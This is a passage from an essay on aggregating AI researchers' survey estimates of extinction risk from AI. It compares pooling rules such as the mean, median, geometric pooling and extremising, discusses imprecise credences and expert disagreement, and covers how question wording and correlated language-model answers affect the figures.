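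The real survey is less sensitive to any single person, because one respondent in 1,321 can't move the mean by more than 0.08 points. It is still very sensitive to the worried minority. The lower half of the respondents contributes at most 2.5 of the mean's 16.2 points, and the next quarter at most 6, because nobody in it answered above 24 percent. The most worried quarter therefore contributes at least 7.7 points, and probably a good deal more. A reader who adopts 16 percent is relying heavily on these people judging the question at least as well as everyone else.

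Whether this is reasonable depends on facts that the numbers don't contain. Another commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* imagines asking ten people for the chance of winning a lottery with random numbers. Nine say 1 in 100 million and one says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, and it would be foolish to buy tickets on that basis. A reply uses the same numbers in a case where the high estimate deserves weight. Ten people estimate your chance of catching, within a year, a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine judge by the sequence's length and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth looks it up in a database, finds that every known variant of the COVID-19 virus contains it, and says 1 in 10.

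Readers of the AI survey would like to know whether it is more like the lottery case or the virus case. We can reject the odd answer about the lottery because we know a little about how lotteries work. But a reader who could confidently reject the high estimates of extinction risk wouldn't need to defer to the researchers.

Averaging moves the result away from whichever end of the scale most answers are near, whether the minority is pessimistic or optimistic. If most researchers had answered 95 percent and a minority had given low estimates, the mean would have been lower than the median.

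### Geometric pooling

The literature on combining experts' probabilities was already large when Genest and Zidek (1986), in *Combining Probability Distributions*, sorted its solutions into a taxonomy. The main rival to the mean in that literature is *geometric pooling*, also called logarithmic pooling. It averages the researchers' odds by multiplication instead of addition. Writing oᵢ for the odds of respondent i,

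pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

pooled probability = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds)

Equivalently, one can average the logarithms of each person's odds and convert the result back into a probability. The log odds are 0 at 50 percent and fall without limit as the probability approaches zero. For the panel of ten, the average is −2.88, which means odds of about 1 to 18 and a pooled probability of 5.3 percent. This is a third of the mean and almost the same as the median.

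Much of the appeal of geometric pooling is that it is sensitive to differences between small probabilities. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) compares two pairs of predictions. The mean of 1 and 10 percent is 5.5 percent, and the mean of 0.1 and 10 percent is 5.05 percent, so the mean barely changes when one expert's estimate falls tenfold. The geometric pool falls from 3.2 percent to 1.0 percent. If that expert has good reason for the lower estimate, the larger drop is clearly the better response.

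An answer near 0 doesn't always reflect knowledge, though. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts predicting the next 20 tosses of a coin. One gives every possible sequence the same chance, about 1 in a million, while the other gives a particular sequence 10 percent. The first is only describing an ordinary coin, and the second has something surprising to report. Yet the geometric pool for that sequence is about 0.03 percent, compared with a mean of 5 percent. With extinction, a very low answer could come from a specific reason to think AI is safe, or simply from the observation that new technologies don't normally kill everyone. In the second case, there is much less reason to let the answer pull the pool down.

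There is also some evidence for geometric pooling from 899 yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that have since been settled. Its average penalty for inaccuracy was 0.410, compared with 0.418 for the median and 0.439 for the mean. The differences are modest, and the forecasts ranged only from 1 to 99 percent, so the test doesn't show how the rules would handle the survey's many zeros.

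### Adding up the parts of a catastrophe

Suppose two researchers each give a 20 percent chance to the outcome in the survey's extinction questions, which combine extinction and severe disempowerment. One splits this into 18 percent for extinction and 2 percent for disempowerment, and the other does the reverse. The mean for each part is 10 percent, and the two means add up to the 20 percent that both researchers gave the combined outcome.

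With geometric pooling, by contrast, the result depends on how finely the survey team happened to divide up the possible outcomes. With more than two outcomes, the rule takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each one, then scales the results to total 100 percent. Here it gives 6, 6 and 80 percent before scaling, and 6.5, 6.5 and 87 percent afterwards. The pooled chance of one catastrophe or the other is therefore 13 percent, although both researchers said 20. Pooling their answers to the combined question would have given 20 percent.

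Dietrich and List report a theorem that supports linear pooling. When there are at least three possible outcomes, linear pooling is the only rule that meets two conditions: the pooled probability of any event depends only on the probabilities individuals give that event, and if everybody has the same probabilities, the pool has them too. The first condition also rules out a kind of manipulation, because nobody can change the pooled probability of snow by adding a question about hail.

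However, Dietrich and List don't think the theorem settles much. They doubt the first condition, since the pooled probability of "snow or wind" should presumably reflect what people think about snow and about wind separately. They think linear pooling can be defended as a fair way to represent a group, but not as a way to use the group's knowledge. This seems slightly too harsh, because the argument about the unknown good judge does justify the mean as a belief, though only by assuming that the other respondents contribute no knowledge.

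### New evidence before or after pooling

The mean has a corresponding weakness when evidence arrives, because the reader's credence depends on whether the averaging happens before or after the update. Suppose the ten researchers and the reader all learn of an experimental result that is four times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. A reader who has already averaged the answers starts at 15.9 percent, multiplies the odds by four, and arrives at 43 percent. If the researchers update their own answers first and the reader then averages them, the result is 30 percent.

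With geometric pooling, it makes no difference whether people update before or after their estimates are pooled. Multiplying everybody's odds by four multiplies the pooled odds by four, so the result is 18 percent either way. Genest proved in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that, under certain regularity conditions, geometric pooling is the only rule with this property, which statisticians call external Bayesianity. Dietrich and List say the additional conditions required for geometric pooling to be the only such rule are technical and not obviously compelling. But they value the property itself, partly because without it, someone who controls a piece of news could influence the group's opinion by choosing when to release the news.

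Defenders of the mean have a good reply, which is easier to explain with an example that Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) use against averaging in *Updating on the Credences of Others*. Two people are predicting two coin tosses. One gives each toss a 1/3 chance of heads, and the other gives each 2/3. Both regard the tosses as independent, so seeing the first wouldn't change either person's prediction for the second. But if you average their probabilities for each of the four possible results and then see the first coin land heads, your credence in heads on the second toss rises from 1/2 to 5/9. Easwaran and colleagues count this as a defect of averaging.

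The correct answer is 5/9 for someone who thinks that one of the two people is right. Heads on the first toss was twice as likely if the second person is right, so the chance that they are right rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the credence in another head becomes 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9. Similarly, the worried researchers had thought the alarming experimental result more likely than the others had, so a reader who trusted both groups equally should now trust the worried group more. Averaging the updated answers with the adjusted weights gives 43 percent rather than 30. The inconsistency arises only if the reader keeps the weights equal after the result comes in.

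### A single zero

If the least worried member of the panel lowers their answer from 0.1 percent to 0.0001 percent, or one in a million, the geometric pool falls from 5.3 percent to about 2.7 percent, while the mean falls by only 0.01 percentage points. If that person answers 0, the product of all the odds is 0, so the geometric pool is 0 even if the other nine all say 99 percent. If one person says 0 and another says 100 percent, the pool is undefined. Dietrich and List avoid these problems by defining geometric pooling only for people who give every possibility a probability above 0.

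Some of the survey's respondents answered 0, and a single 0 makes the geometric pool 0. One could replace the zeros with a small number, on the theory that people meant "too small to bother with", but the choice of number then largely determines the result. Suppose the three lowest members of the panel had all answered 0. The geometric pool is 6.6 percent if the zeros are replaced with 1 percent, 3.4 percent if they are replaced with 0.1 percent, and 0.4 percent if they are replaced with one in a million. The arithmetic mean stays between 15.7 and 16.0 percent in all three cases.

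This is probably the strongest practical reason to prefer the mean for this survey. A researcher who typed 0 very likely didn't consider whether they meant one in a thousand or one in a million, and a pooling rule shouldn't depend on a distinction that respondents never made. Careless answers near the top of the scale affect the mean, but one among 1,321 changes it only slightly.

### What Adamczewski's reanalysis found

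Adamczewski met the same problems when he reanalysed the 2023 data, but his report covers only the questions about when machines would reach various milestones, not those about good and bad outcomes. For the timing questions, each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The original team fitted a curve to each person's pairs and took the mean of the curves, and Adamczewski tried other ways of combining them.

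Averaging the years themselves did not work. When the team asked how many years it would take to reach a 50 percent chance that machines could do every occupation, the median answer was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000, because respondents could type enormous numbers. Geometric pooling also failed, because many of the fitted curves were indistinguishable from 0 or 1 in nearly every year, and many respondents had typed 0 or 100 percent.

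This left the mean and the median of the probabilities. Adamczewski chose the median, but he rates his confidence that this is an improvement as "very low" and calls the mean a reasonable option. He chose it for convenience, because the median comes out the same whether one takes it over the probabilities for a given year or over the years for a given probability. His headline date for a 50 percent chance of full automation is 2073, while the original paper gives 2047 for all tasks. The gap doesn't measure the effect of the median alone, because he also merged the questions about tasks and occupations.

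In each of the six plots where he compares the two rules, the median is lower than the mean for early years, when most researchers think the milestone unlikely, and higher for late years, when most think it likely. The median is therefore always closer to 0% or 100% than the mean is. The extinction answers resemble those for the early years, so their median is, as expected, lower than their mean.

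He also tried geometric pooling after winsorising the answers, which means moving the most extreme ones inward. The result roughly matched the mean when he raised every probability below about 10 percent to 10 and lowered every one above 90 to 90. He thinks this is an extreme amount of distrust, particularly because half the respondents had been asked for the years at which they would give exactly 10 and 90 percent. Similarly, raising every answer below 10 percent to 10 in the panel of ten brings its geometric pool to 16.7 percent, close to the mean of 15.9. On the extinction question, this would mean dismissing the median answer, 5 percent, as too extreme to take at face value. A reader who finds that absurd has some reason to think the mean is too high. But readers who adopt the mean because they don't know whom to trust haven't dismissed the low answers, since they give each one the same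 chance of being right as each high one.

### Extremising

Like the mean and the median, a geometric pool always lies between the lowest and highest answers. This is a drawback when experts hold different evidence, as in Finney's two-coin case. Dietrich and List imagine a panel of climate experts who each have private evidence that greenhouse gases have passed a critical threshold, and who each put the probability at 90 percent. Their combined evidence would justify a higher probability.

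A simple correction for this is *extremising*, which means pooling the answers and then moving the result away from 50 percent, usually by multiplying the pooled log odds by a number greater than 1. A multiplier of 1.5 lowers the panel's geometric pool from 5.3 percent to about 1.3 percent. The practice has had some success. Satopää and colleagues pooled the forecasts of about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions, and *Aggregating forecasts*, an online discussion of their work, puts the best multiplier between 1.161 and 3.921. For the panel of ten, the ends of that range give 3.4 percent and about 1 in 80,000.

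Extremising makes sense only if the experts hold different information, and AI researchers get much of theirs from the same papers. They may resemble the experts in a simulation run by a commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds*. Those experts all watched the same evidence unfold, but each stopped watching at a different random moment. Geometric pooling did better than the mean, because a forecast far from the starting point usually came from someone who had watched for longer. Extremising was not justified, since the person who watched longest already knew everything the others knew. If AI researchers differ mostly in how much of the same literature they have read, making their pooled answer more extreme would count the same evidence several times.

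Which way to push the average also depends on where the experts started. Suppose two experts with independent evidence both arrive at 25 percent. If they started at 50 percent, each has found evidence that favours "no" by 3 to 1, and together the findings lower the probability to 10 percent. If they started at 10 percent, each has found evidence that favours "yes" by 3 to 1, and together the findings raise it to 50 percent. Multiplying the log odds assumes a start at 50 percent, but a researcher has no obvious reason to start there on human extinction. Someone who supposes that the researchers started at 1 percent should push the panel's 5.3 percent away from 1 percent, and the same multiplier of 1.5 then gives 11.7 percent instead of 1.3 percent.

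### Treating each answer as evidence

A Bayesian would say that we have been asking the wrong question. Another person's credence is a fact about the world, like a thermometer reading, and the reader should ask how strongly it supports the hypothesis. If H is the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe, the reader who hears that a researcher's answer is q should use Bayes' theorem:

new odds of H = old odds of H × P(answer is q | H) / P(answer is q | not H)

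Easwaran and colleagues think this is the correct method for anyone who has the probabilities it requires, but that people usually don't have them. For example, someone who has just met a professor from a distant university has no prior opinions about what that professor would say if H were true. The calculation also quickly becomes unmanageable. With four basic possibilities and two other people whose credences come in tenths, it requires probabilities for more than 300,000 combinations.

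They therefore propose a shortcut called Upco, for "updating on the credences of others". It assumes that the probability of a person reporting a given credence is proportional to that credence if the claim is true, and to one minus that credence if it is false. The fraction in Bayes' theorem then reduces to q/(1 − q), the other person's odds, so you just multiply your odds by theirs. If you and a friend are each 80 percent sure that a certain horse won a race, you each have odds of 4 to 1, which multiply to 16 to 1, or about 94 percent. Averaging would leave you both at 80 percent, even though each of you has gained evidence from the other.

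In its basic form, Upco is for people who are equally reliable and have independent evidence. *Updating on the evidence of others* shows that, for opinions about objective chances, Upco effectively adds the other person's evidence to your own, and that laypeople can sometimes use it to resolve disagreements between experts. The extinction survey seems a poor candidate for Upco. If a reader who starts at 50 percent multiplies the odds of all ten panel members, the chance of catastrophe is about 1 in 3 trillion. This is far lower than any panel member's estimate, including the one of 0.1 percent, and it is absurd when one of the ten thinks catastrophe is more likely than not.

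Geometric pooling, extremising and Upco turn out to be versions of one formula. Let m be the average of the panel's log odds, b the log odds of the credence that everyone started from, and k the number of independent pieces of evidence to which their answers amount. Then

pooled log odds = b + k × (m − b)

With k = 1 this is geometric pooling, and with k = 10 it treats the ten researchers as independent witnesses. The table gives the pooled probability for the same ten answers under two assumptions about everyone's prior probability.

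| k | Everyone started at 50% | Everyone started at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 1.5 | 1.3% | 11.7% |
| 3 | 0.02% | 64% |
| 10 | about 1 in 3 trillion | 99.9997% |

The bottom row shows the risk of assuming independence. The same ten people's answers make catastrophe either practically impossible or practically certain, depending on a starting point that the survey didn't measure. Easwaran and colleagues call Upco a rule of thumb and offer variants for people who share background knowledge. In *Support for Geometric Pooling*, Baccelli and Stewart identify conditions under which the full Bayesian answer coincides with geometric pooling, but they describe those conditions as restrictive.

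The Bayesian approach is surely right in principle, but it requires estimates of k and b from a reader who deferred because they knew too little to judge the question. With k near 1, the starting point hardly matters and the formula gives about 5 percent, provided that nobody answered 0. The mean needs neither estimate and can include zeros. It assumes that the researchers' answers don't reinforce one another and that the most worried quarter are as likely to be right as anybody else. For someone who accepts these assumptions and has to act on a single number, 16 percent is a better choice than 5, mainly because wrongly ignoring the worried researchers would do much more harm than wrongly listening to them.

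## The case for holding a range instead of one number

The mean answer to the main extinction question in 2023 was 16.2 percent. It would have been the same if all 1,321 researchers had answered 16.2 percent, or if 214 had been certain of catastrophe and the other 1,107 certain of safety. The actual answers were more spread out than in the first case and less than in the second. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports that the middle 90 percent of them ran from 0 to 70 percent.

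A modest reasoner who would adopt 16 percent in all three cases seems to be ignoring how much the researchers disagree. The pooled number may already account for this, if the disagreement is just ordinary uncertainty. But perhaps the reasoner should hold a range, such as 1 to 20 percent, without narrowing it further. Or perhaps people who disagree this much have no expertise on the question, which would leave nobody to defer to.

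### How much of the uncertainty is disagreement

Researchers disagree with one another, but most of them are also unsure individually, like the 64 percent who gave some probability to both the best and the worst outcomes. For the extinction question we can work out how much each kind of uncertainty contributes. If pᵢ is one researcher's answer and p̄ is the mean, then

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ

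The uncertainty of a reader who adopts the mean, measured as variance, is the average researcher's own uncertainty plus the disagreement between researchers. With a mean of 16.2 percent and a standard deviation of 23 points, this comes to 0.136 = 0.083 + 0.053. So disagreement accounts for about 39 percent of the reader's uncertainty, and the researchers' own uncertainty accounts for the rest.

The case for a single number is that the two kinds of uncertainty affect a bet in the same way. Suppose you toss a coin to choose between two bags, one with no black balls and one with 32 black balls out of 100, and then draw a ball. The chance of a black ball is 16 percent, the same as if you were drawing from one bag with 16 black balls out of 100. The difference matters only if you can look inside the chosen bag before betting. Similarly, the spread of the survey answers affects how far a reader's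 credence would move if they learned whom to trust. If the most worried quarter of researchers turned out to have misread the question, the mean of the remaining answers would be below 12 percent, whereas in a unanimous field it would still be 16.

This argument treats each answer as equally likely to be right. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) point out that when respondents' answers differ widely, few can be close to the truth, though averages of many noisy predictions have been fairly accurate in other settings.

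Some of the noise may come from haste. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, a talk about interviewing experts, Morgan imagines asking a colleague for the longest time a drive to the airport could take. The colleague says 45 minutes. Asked whether it has ever taken longer, he remembers a 60-minute drive and a missed flight, and raises his answer to 65. Some of the AI researchers would probably have changed their answers too if anyone had asked them follow-up questions like this, but nobody did.

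### Experts with different models of the world

Morgan, an engineer who has spent years collecting climate scientists' probabilities, thinks it is generally better to show the range of expert judgments than to combine them. He warns that if experts are using very different models of how the world works, the combined result may not represent anybody's judgment. One AI researcher might say 0.1 percent because software does what its owners tell it, while another says 40 percent because she expects advanced systems to pursue their own goals. Their average is about 20 percent, which neither believes. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold* (2016), a study of river restoration, similarly suggests that large differences may reflect schools of thought, and that analysing each school's judgments separately may be best.

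A defender of the mean can reply that the 20 percent is the judgment of a reader who is uncertain which researcher has the right model. That seems correct, but it again assumes that each school's chance of being right is proportional to its size, and *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* (2010) cautions that this may be false. Morgan chooses experts to cover every major perspective in the field, not to form a representative sample, so the number holding each view reflects his choices.

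The best argument for a range applies when the reader has no basis at all for weighting conflicting estimates. If one school of researchers estimates the risk at 1 percent and another at 20 percent, different weights give every figure from 1 to 20 percent, and the reader has no reason to choose one over another.

### Acting on a range

Philosophers call a credence held as a range imprecise. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) gives an example in which such a credence seems natural. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems unjustified, even for someone with unlimited time to think, because the evidence is too unspecific to support one.

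Elga nonetheless argues that perfectly rational people always have exact credences. He imagines offering someone two bets on rain, one right after the other. The first loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5, so turning both down is a mistake. Someone with an exact credence would take at least one, because the first is worth taking if their credence in rain is below 60 percent and the second if it is above 40 percent. But if your credence in rain is 10 to 80 percent, each bet looks good at one end of the range and bad at the other. If that makes each bet optional, you can rationally turn down both.

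The same problem can arise with AI. Suppose a government puts the risk at 1 to 20 percent and owns a safeguard that would prevent 100 units of damage in a catastrophe. In the morning someone offers to buy it for 11 units, and in the afternoon someone else offers to sell the government an identical one for 9. By its estimate, a safeguard is worth between 1 and 20 units, so the government may decline both offers. It then ends the day with one safeguard, when it could have had one safeguard and 2 extra units.

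Elga considers several rules that would prevent this and rejects them all:

- The government could act on the midpoint of its range, 10.5 percent. But if the evidence is too vague to support an exact credence, it should also be too vague to support an exact price.
- Its range could narrow with each choice, so that refusing to sell at 11 leaves it with a credence of 11 to 20 percent. But refusing an offer isn't evidence about AI, just as putting on a poncho isn't evidence of rain.
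- It could plan ahead, or judge the day's choices as a sequence, so that refusing the first offer commits it to accepting the second. Elga objects that buying the second safeguard has the same consequences whatever happened in the morning, so someone who cares only about consequences has no reason to treat the offer differently.

Several philosophers have defended imprecise credences against Elga's argument. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that people with them can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also thinks Elga hasn't proved his case. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, says we can escape the argument by treating imprecise credences as a kind of vagueness.

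One way to develop the idea of vagueness is to check which choices are better at each exact figure in the range. Selling the safeguard is better than keeping it at any credence below 11 percent, and buying the second one is better than declining it at any credence above 9 percent. At every figure from 1 to 20 percent, then, accepting at least one offer is better than refusing both. Refusing both is therefore definitely wrong, even if it is unsettled which offer to accept, just as a man can be definitely either tall or not tall when it is unsettled which.

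This gives the right verdict on the whole day, but the government still needs a policy for the morning. It can sell, buy or do both, and for each option there is an exact credence that would lead someone to choose it. So in this example, a government that avoids the mistake behaves as it would with an exact credence.

Elga's conclusion applies only to perfectly rational agents, and he explicitly says that the evidence may permit more than one exact credence. A reader of the survey could therefore treat each number from 1 to 20 percent as a defensible credence, pick one, and keep it until new evidence arrives. This is probably the best use of the range, because the reader can acknowledge that the survey doesn't settle the number and still compare offers.

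A reader who holds a range also has to choose where it ends, because the survey doesn't settle that. A range of 1 to 20 percent covers roughly the middle half of the answers, but the middle 90 percent runs from 0 to 70, and choosing a cut-off is about as arbitrary as choosing a pooling rule. The choice affects the range the reader holds after seeing new evidence. Evidence that is four times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't would change a range of 1 to 20 percent to about 4 to 50 percent, and a range of 0 to 70 percent to about 0 to 90 percent.

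### Whether the researchers have any expertise to defer to

A more sceptical reader will say that the disagreement makes the survey useless. Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, cautions that people can know a great deal about a topic and still have little or no basis for predictions about it. He thinks this is a greater concern the more the outcome depends on how individuals and societies behave. Whether AI causes a catastrophe depends partly on what companies and governments do with it, and few machine-learning researchers study that. Morgan adds that expert elicitation should build on the best available research. Researchers asked about human extinction had no tested models to build on, and their answers, which ranged from 0 to 100 percent, are roughly what one would expect from people without a method.

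People who can't estimate a probability well may still recognise a decisive argument. Most chess players can't find a checkmate ten moves ahead, but they can follow one if somebody shows it to them. Over half of the machine-learning researchers surveyed gave the worst outcome at least a 5 percent chance. If someone had shown that advanced AI couldn't cause extinction, most of them would presumably have understood and given a lower number. Grace and colleagues similarly conclude from the spread that there is no strong evidence, understood by all experts, that such an outcome is either certain or implausible. The inference isn't conclusive, because people who knew nothing about the subject would also disagree, even about something impossible. But it does count against a reader who says 0 or 99 percent and claims that the matter is obvious to anyone who understands AI.

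It also takes a lot of confidence to dismiss the survey completely. Suppose a reader thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that the researchers' mean is a good guide, and would otherwise put the risk at 0.1 percent because new technologies don't normally wipe people out. Their credence should be

0.2 × 16.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 3.3 percent.

To put the risk of extinction below 1 percent, a deferential reasoner who uses the survey's mean estimate would have to be about 94 percent sure that the survey is no guide at all. If they use the median of 5 percent instead, they would still have to be about 82 percent sure.

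### Whether some researchers should count for more

A reader who could tell which school was better informed wouldn't need to treat them equally. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field looked for differences in knowledge. He emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and got 111 responses (about 10 percent). Two thirds of the respondents were academics and 16 percent worked in industry. Only ten were AI safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

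Respondents rated their familiarity with four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety. They also rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", before and after reading one of four short texts. Only 87 people reached the final third of the survey. The survey measured agreement with these statements, so its results can't be converted directly into probabilities of extinction.

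The answers formed two clusters. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool and tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can switch them off, and that people overstate the risk of catastrophe. People in the second see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent and tend to expect it to develop drives toward self-preservation and control. These are very different models of the world, so Morgan's warning about combining experts' judgments seems to apply.

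The people who viewed AI as a tool tended to know less about AI safety. Sixty-three percent of all respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Only 21 percent knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of it, which doesn't match the paper's table.) Of the people who knew about "scalable oversight", or methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than humans, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

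Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. If so, a modest reasoner should give more weight to people who know the research. But the correlations are weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlates at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in it. Familiarity has almost no correlation (0.09) with the belief that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which 77 percent of respondents held.

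The direction of causation is also unclear. Some people must have learned the vocabulary of AI safety because they were already worried, as with the researchers who had thought most about AI's social impacts. If low concern came mainly from ignorance, one might expect the reading to have raised concern. Opinions barely moved, although a few minutes of reading is a weak test.

Giving more weight to technical knowledge might favour the less worried respondents. Those who knew more about Markov random fields, a fairly specialised topic in machine learning, were more likely to think human-level AI "too far away to be worth worrying about" (a correlation of 0.28). Readers who give more weight to respondents who know about AI safety would therefore adjust the average in the opposite direction from readers who favour those who know about machine learning.

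Giving better-informed researchers moderately more weight wouldn't change the average much. Suppose, for illustration, that the best-informed 21 percent of researchers gave extinction a mean probability of 25 percent and the others gave it 14 percent. The overall mean would be about 16 percent. Counting the informed group twice would raise it to about 18 percent, and counting them four times, to about 20. Unless a reader has a better test of who is reliable, equal weights seem reasonable, and getting them slightly wrong matters less than choosing between the median and the mean.

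### Why agreement can mislead

If wide disagreement is a reason for doubt, it is tempting to treat close agreement as a reason for confidence. But this depends on whether people reached their answers separately. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* (2021) lists dependence between forecasters among the main obstacles to combining their judgments, and says that advice from highly correlated sources is unlikely to improve accuracy. Suppose n people make estimates with errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. Their average is then only as accurate as the average of

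n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. For 1,321 researchers and a correlation of just 0.1, this is about 10. The mean's sampling error of 0.6 points shows only how precisely the survey measured researchers' opinions. If they all read the same papers and made the same mistake, a larger survey would have measured the mistake more precisely.

This can happen even in physics. Morgan shows a chart of the recommended values for the speed of light, which physicists published with margins of error. For more than two decades, those margins didn't include the value that physicists accept today.

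The 241 language models whose median answer was 10 percent are a more extreme case. In November 2026, Julian Kauk put the main extinction question to them word for word and averaged five answers from each. The models came from 33 developers, but the standard deviation of their answers was only 4.6 points, a fifth of the researchers'. It fell from 5.5 points among models released before March 5, 2026, to 3.4 among later ones. Treating the models as 241 independent experts would put the sampling error of their mean at about 0.3 points, making them look like a much better source than the researchers.

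The models' answers are clearly not independent. The models learned from much of the same text, which probably included reports of the surveys, and 18 percent of their explanations mentioned polls, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among humans. A reader who averages the models' 10 percent with the researchers' 16 percent would partly count the researchers twice.

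The models' estimates may reflect more than the published figures. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from 7 percent for a typical model at the lowest prices to 13 percent at the highest. Kauk considers whether this reflects some understanding of what AI systems can do, but says the data don't show that it does. He suggests testing whether the estimates persist in models trained without the published figures. Until someone does that, a reader should give the 241 answers little more weight than a single one.

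## How question wording and participation shape the answers

Any pooling rule a modest reasoner adopts can only combine the numbers that researchers typed. Grace and colleagues estimated that the 2023 questionnaire took a median of 16 minutes, and the question about extinction came at the end, so most people probably spent less than a minute on it. An answer formed that quickly can easily depend on the exact wording of the question. The survey could also record respondents' beliefs perfectly and still mislead a reader about the field if unusually worried people were more likely to take part.

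### Inconsistent answers to similar questions

In both 2022 and 2023, the median estimate was 5 percent for extinction from "future AI advances" but 10 percent for extinction from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", even though the second is a case of the first and so can't be more probable.

The two questions went to different, randomly chosen people, so the groups should have held similar beliefs on average, and the gap must come from either the wording or chance. In 2023 the means were 16.2 and 19.4 percent, a gap of 3.2 points with a standard error of about 1.2. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since it would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred surveys. The 2022 gap was 4.8 points, but with about 150 people in each group it could have been chance. The difference in medians makes the effect look larger than it is, because answers cluster on round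 numbers and a small shift can move the median from 5 to 10 percent.

The version with a 100-year limit also went to a separate random group. Its median was 5 percent, the same as without the limit, and its mean was 14.4 percent, close enough to the mean without the limit that the difference could be due to chance. A researcher who expects HLMI by the middle of the century, and most of the danger soon afterwards, could reasonably give the same estimate with or without the limit. But respondents who ignored the limit would also have given similar answers.

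Other people's answers do vary with the time limit. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* surveyed 395 Americans, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 1 percent within 50 years, 5 percent within 100 and 20 percent within 500. Their 5 percent covered extinction from any cause, while the researchers' 5 percent covered only AI but included disempowerment, so it is a little suspicious that both groups gave the same round number.

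Nearly everyone answered the outcome question and one of the three extinction questions. In 2023 the mean probability given to "extremely bad" was 9 percent, while the mean across the extinction questions, weighted by the number of answers, was 16.6 percent. Much the same people therefore gave nearly twice the probability to what looks like a narrower outcome.

Only the outcome question assumes that HLMI will exist, but that difference could reconcile the two figures only on strange assumptions. Suppose researchers think there is an 80 percent chance that HLMI will ever exist. A 9 percent risk if it does adds 7.2 percentage points to the total. For the total to reach 16.6 percent, the risk if HLMI never exists would have to be 47 percent, so AI would have to be about five times as dangerous if it never became able to do every job as it would be if it did.

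A better explanation is that some researchers don't regard disempowerment as extremely bad. Someone who expects machines to take over permanently but treat people well might classify that outcome as "on balance bad", or even as good. That could account for some of the gap, but nobody knows how much. Whatever the cause, the gap comes mostly from the more worried half of the sample, because the median was 5 percent both for the outcome question and for the extinction questions combined, and answers of 5 percent or less can't add much to either mean.

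### Why the wording might matter

The result for the control question resembles the *conjunction fallacy*, the mistake of judging a specific combination of events more probable than one of its parts. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some people how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people, and asked others how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause a flood that drowned more than 1,000. The second group gave higher estimates, although an earthquake in California is only one of the ways such a flood could happen. A specific cause makes an event easier to imagine, and people seem to treat that ease as a sign that the event is likely.

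If so, specifying how AI would cause extinction may raise estimates of the risk, contrary to what one common complaint about the survey implies. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who took part and later regretted it, objects in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey didn't specify how extinction would happen. The control question came closest to doing so, and it drew the highest answers.

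Some people may have misread the control question. It asked for the probability of our inability to control AI leading to catastrophe, which presumably means "how likely is it that we lose control and this destroys us?" A hurried reader could take it to mean "if we can't control AI, how likely is it to destroy us?" People who read it this second way would take the loss of control for granted, so their answers should be higher.

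The low mean on the outcome question may have more to do with its five boxes. People who divide 100 percent among several categories tend to start from an even split and adjust too little. An even split puts 20 percent in each of five boxes, but a yes-or-no question has only two possible outcomes, so an even split gives each 50. Suppose each answer was a compromise, with three quarters of the weight on the person's real belief and a quarter on the even split. If the real beliefs averaged 5.3 percent, the means would be

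0.75 × 5.3 + 0.25 × 20 = 9.0 percent for the outcome question,

0.75 × 5.3 + 0.25 × 50 = 16.5 percent for the extinction questions.

These are almost exactly the survey's means. If the model is right, both means overstate what researchers believe. But it can't be right for everyone, because it implies that nobody would answer below 5 percent on the outcome question or below 12.5 percent on the extinction questions, and a great many people did. Perhaps the even split strongly affects a minority of respondents and hardly affects the rest.

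The preference for round numbers mainly affects the median. For someone who thinks in multiples of five, 5 is the smallest answer above 0, so an answer of 5 may represent any belief from 2 to 7 percent. On the 2023 outcome question, 58 percent of respondents gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 5 percent, and about 20 percent gave it from 5 to just under 10. If two fifths of that 20 percent believed the probability was lower, such as 2 or 3 percent, researchers' median belief would be below 5.

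### The experiment with "1 in X"

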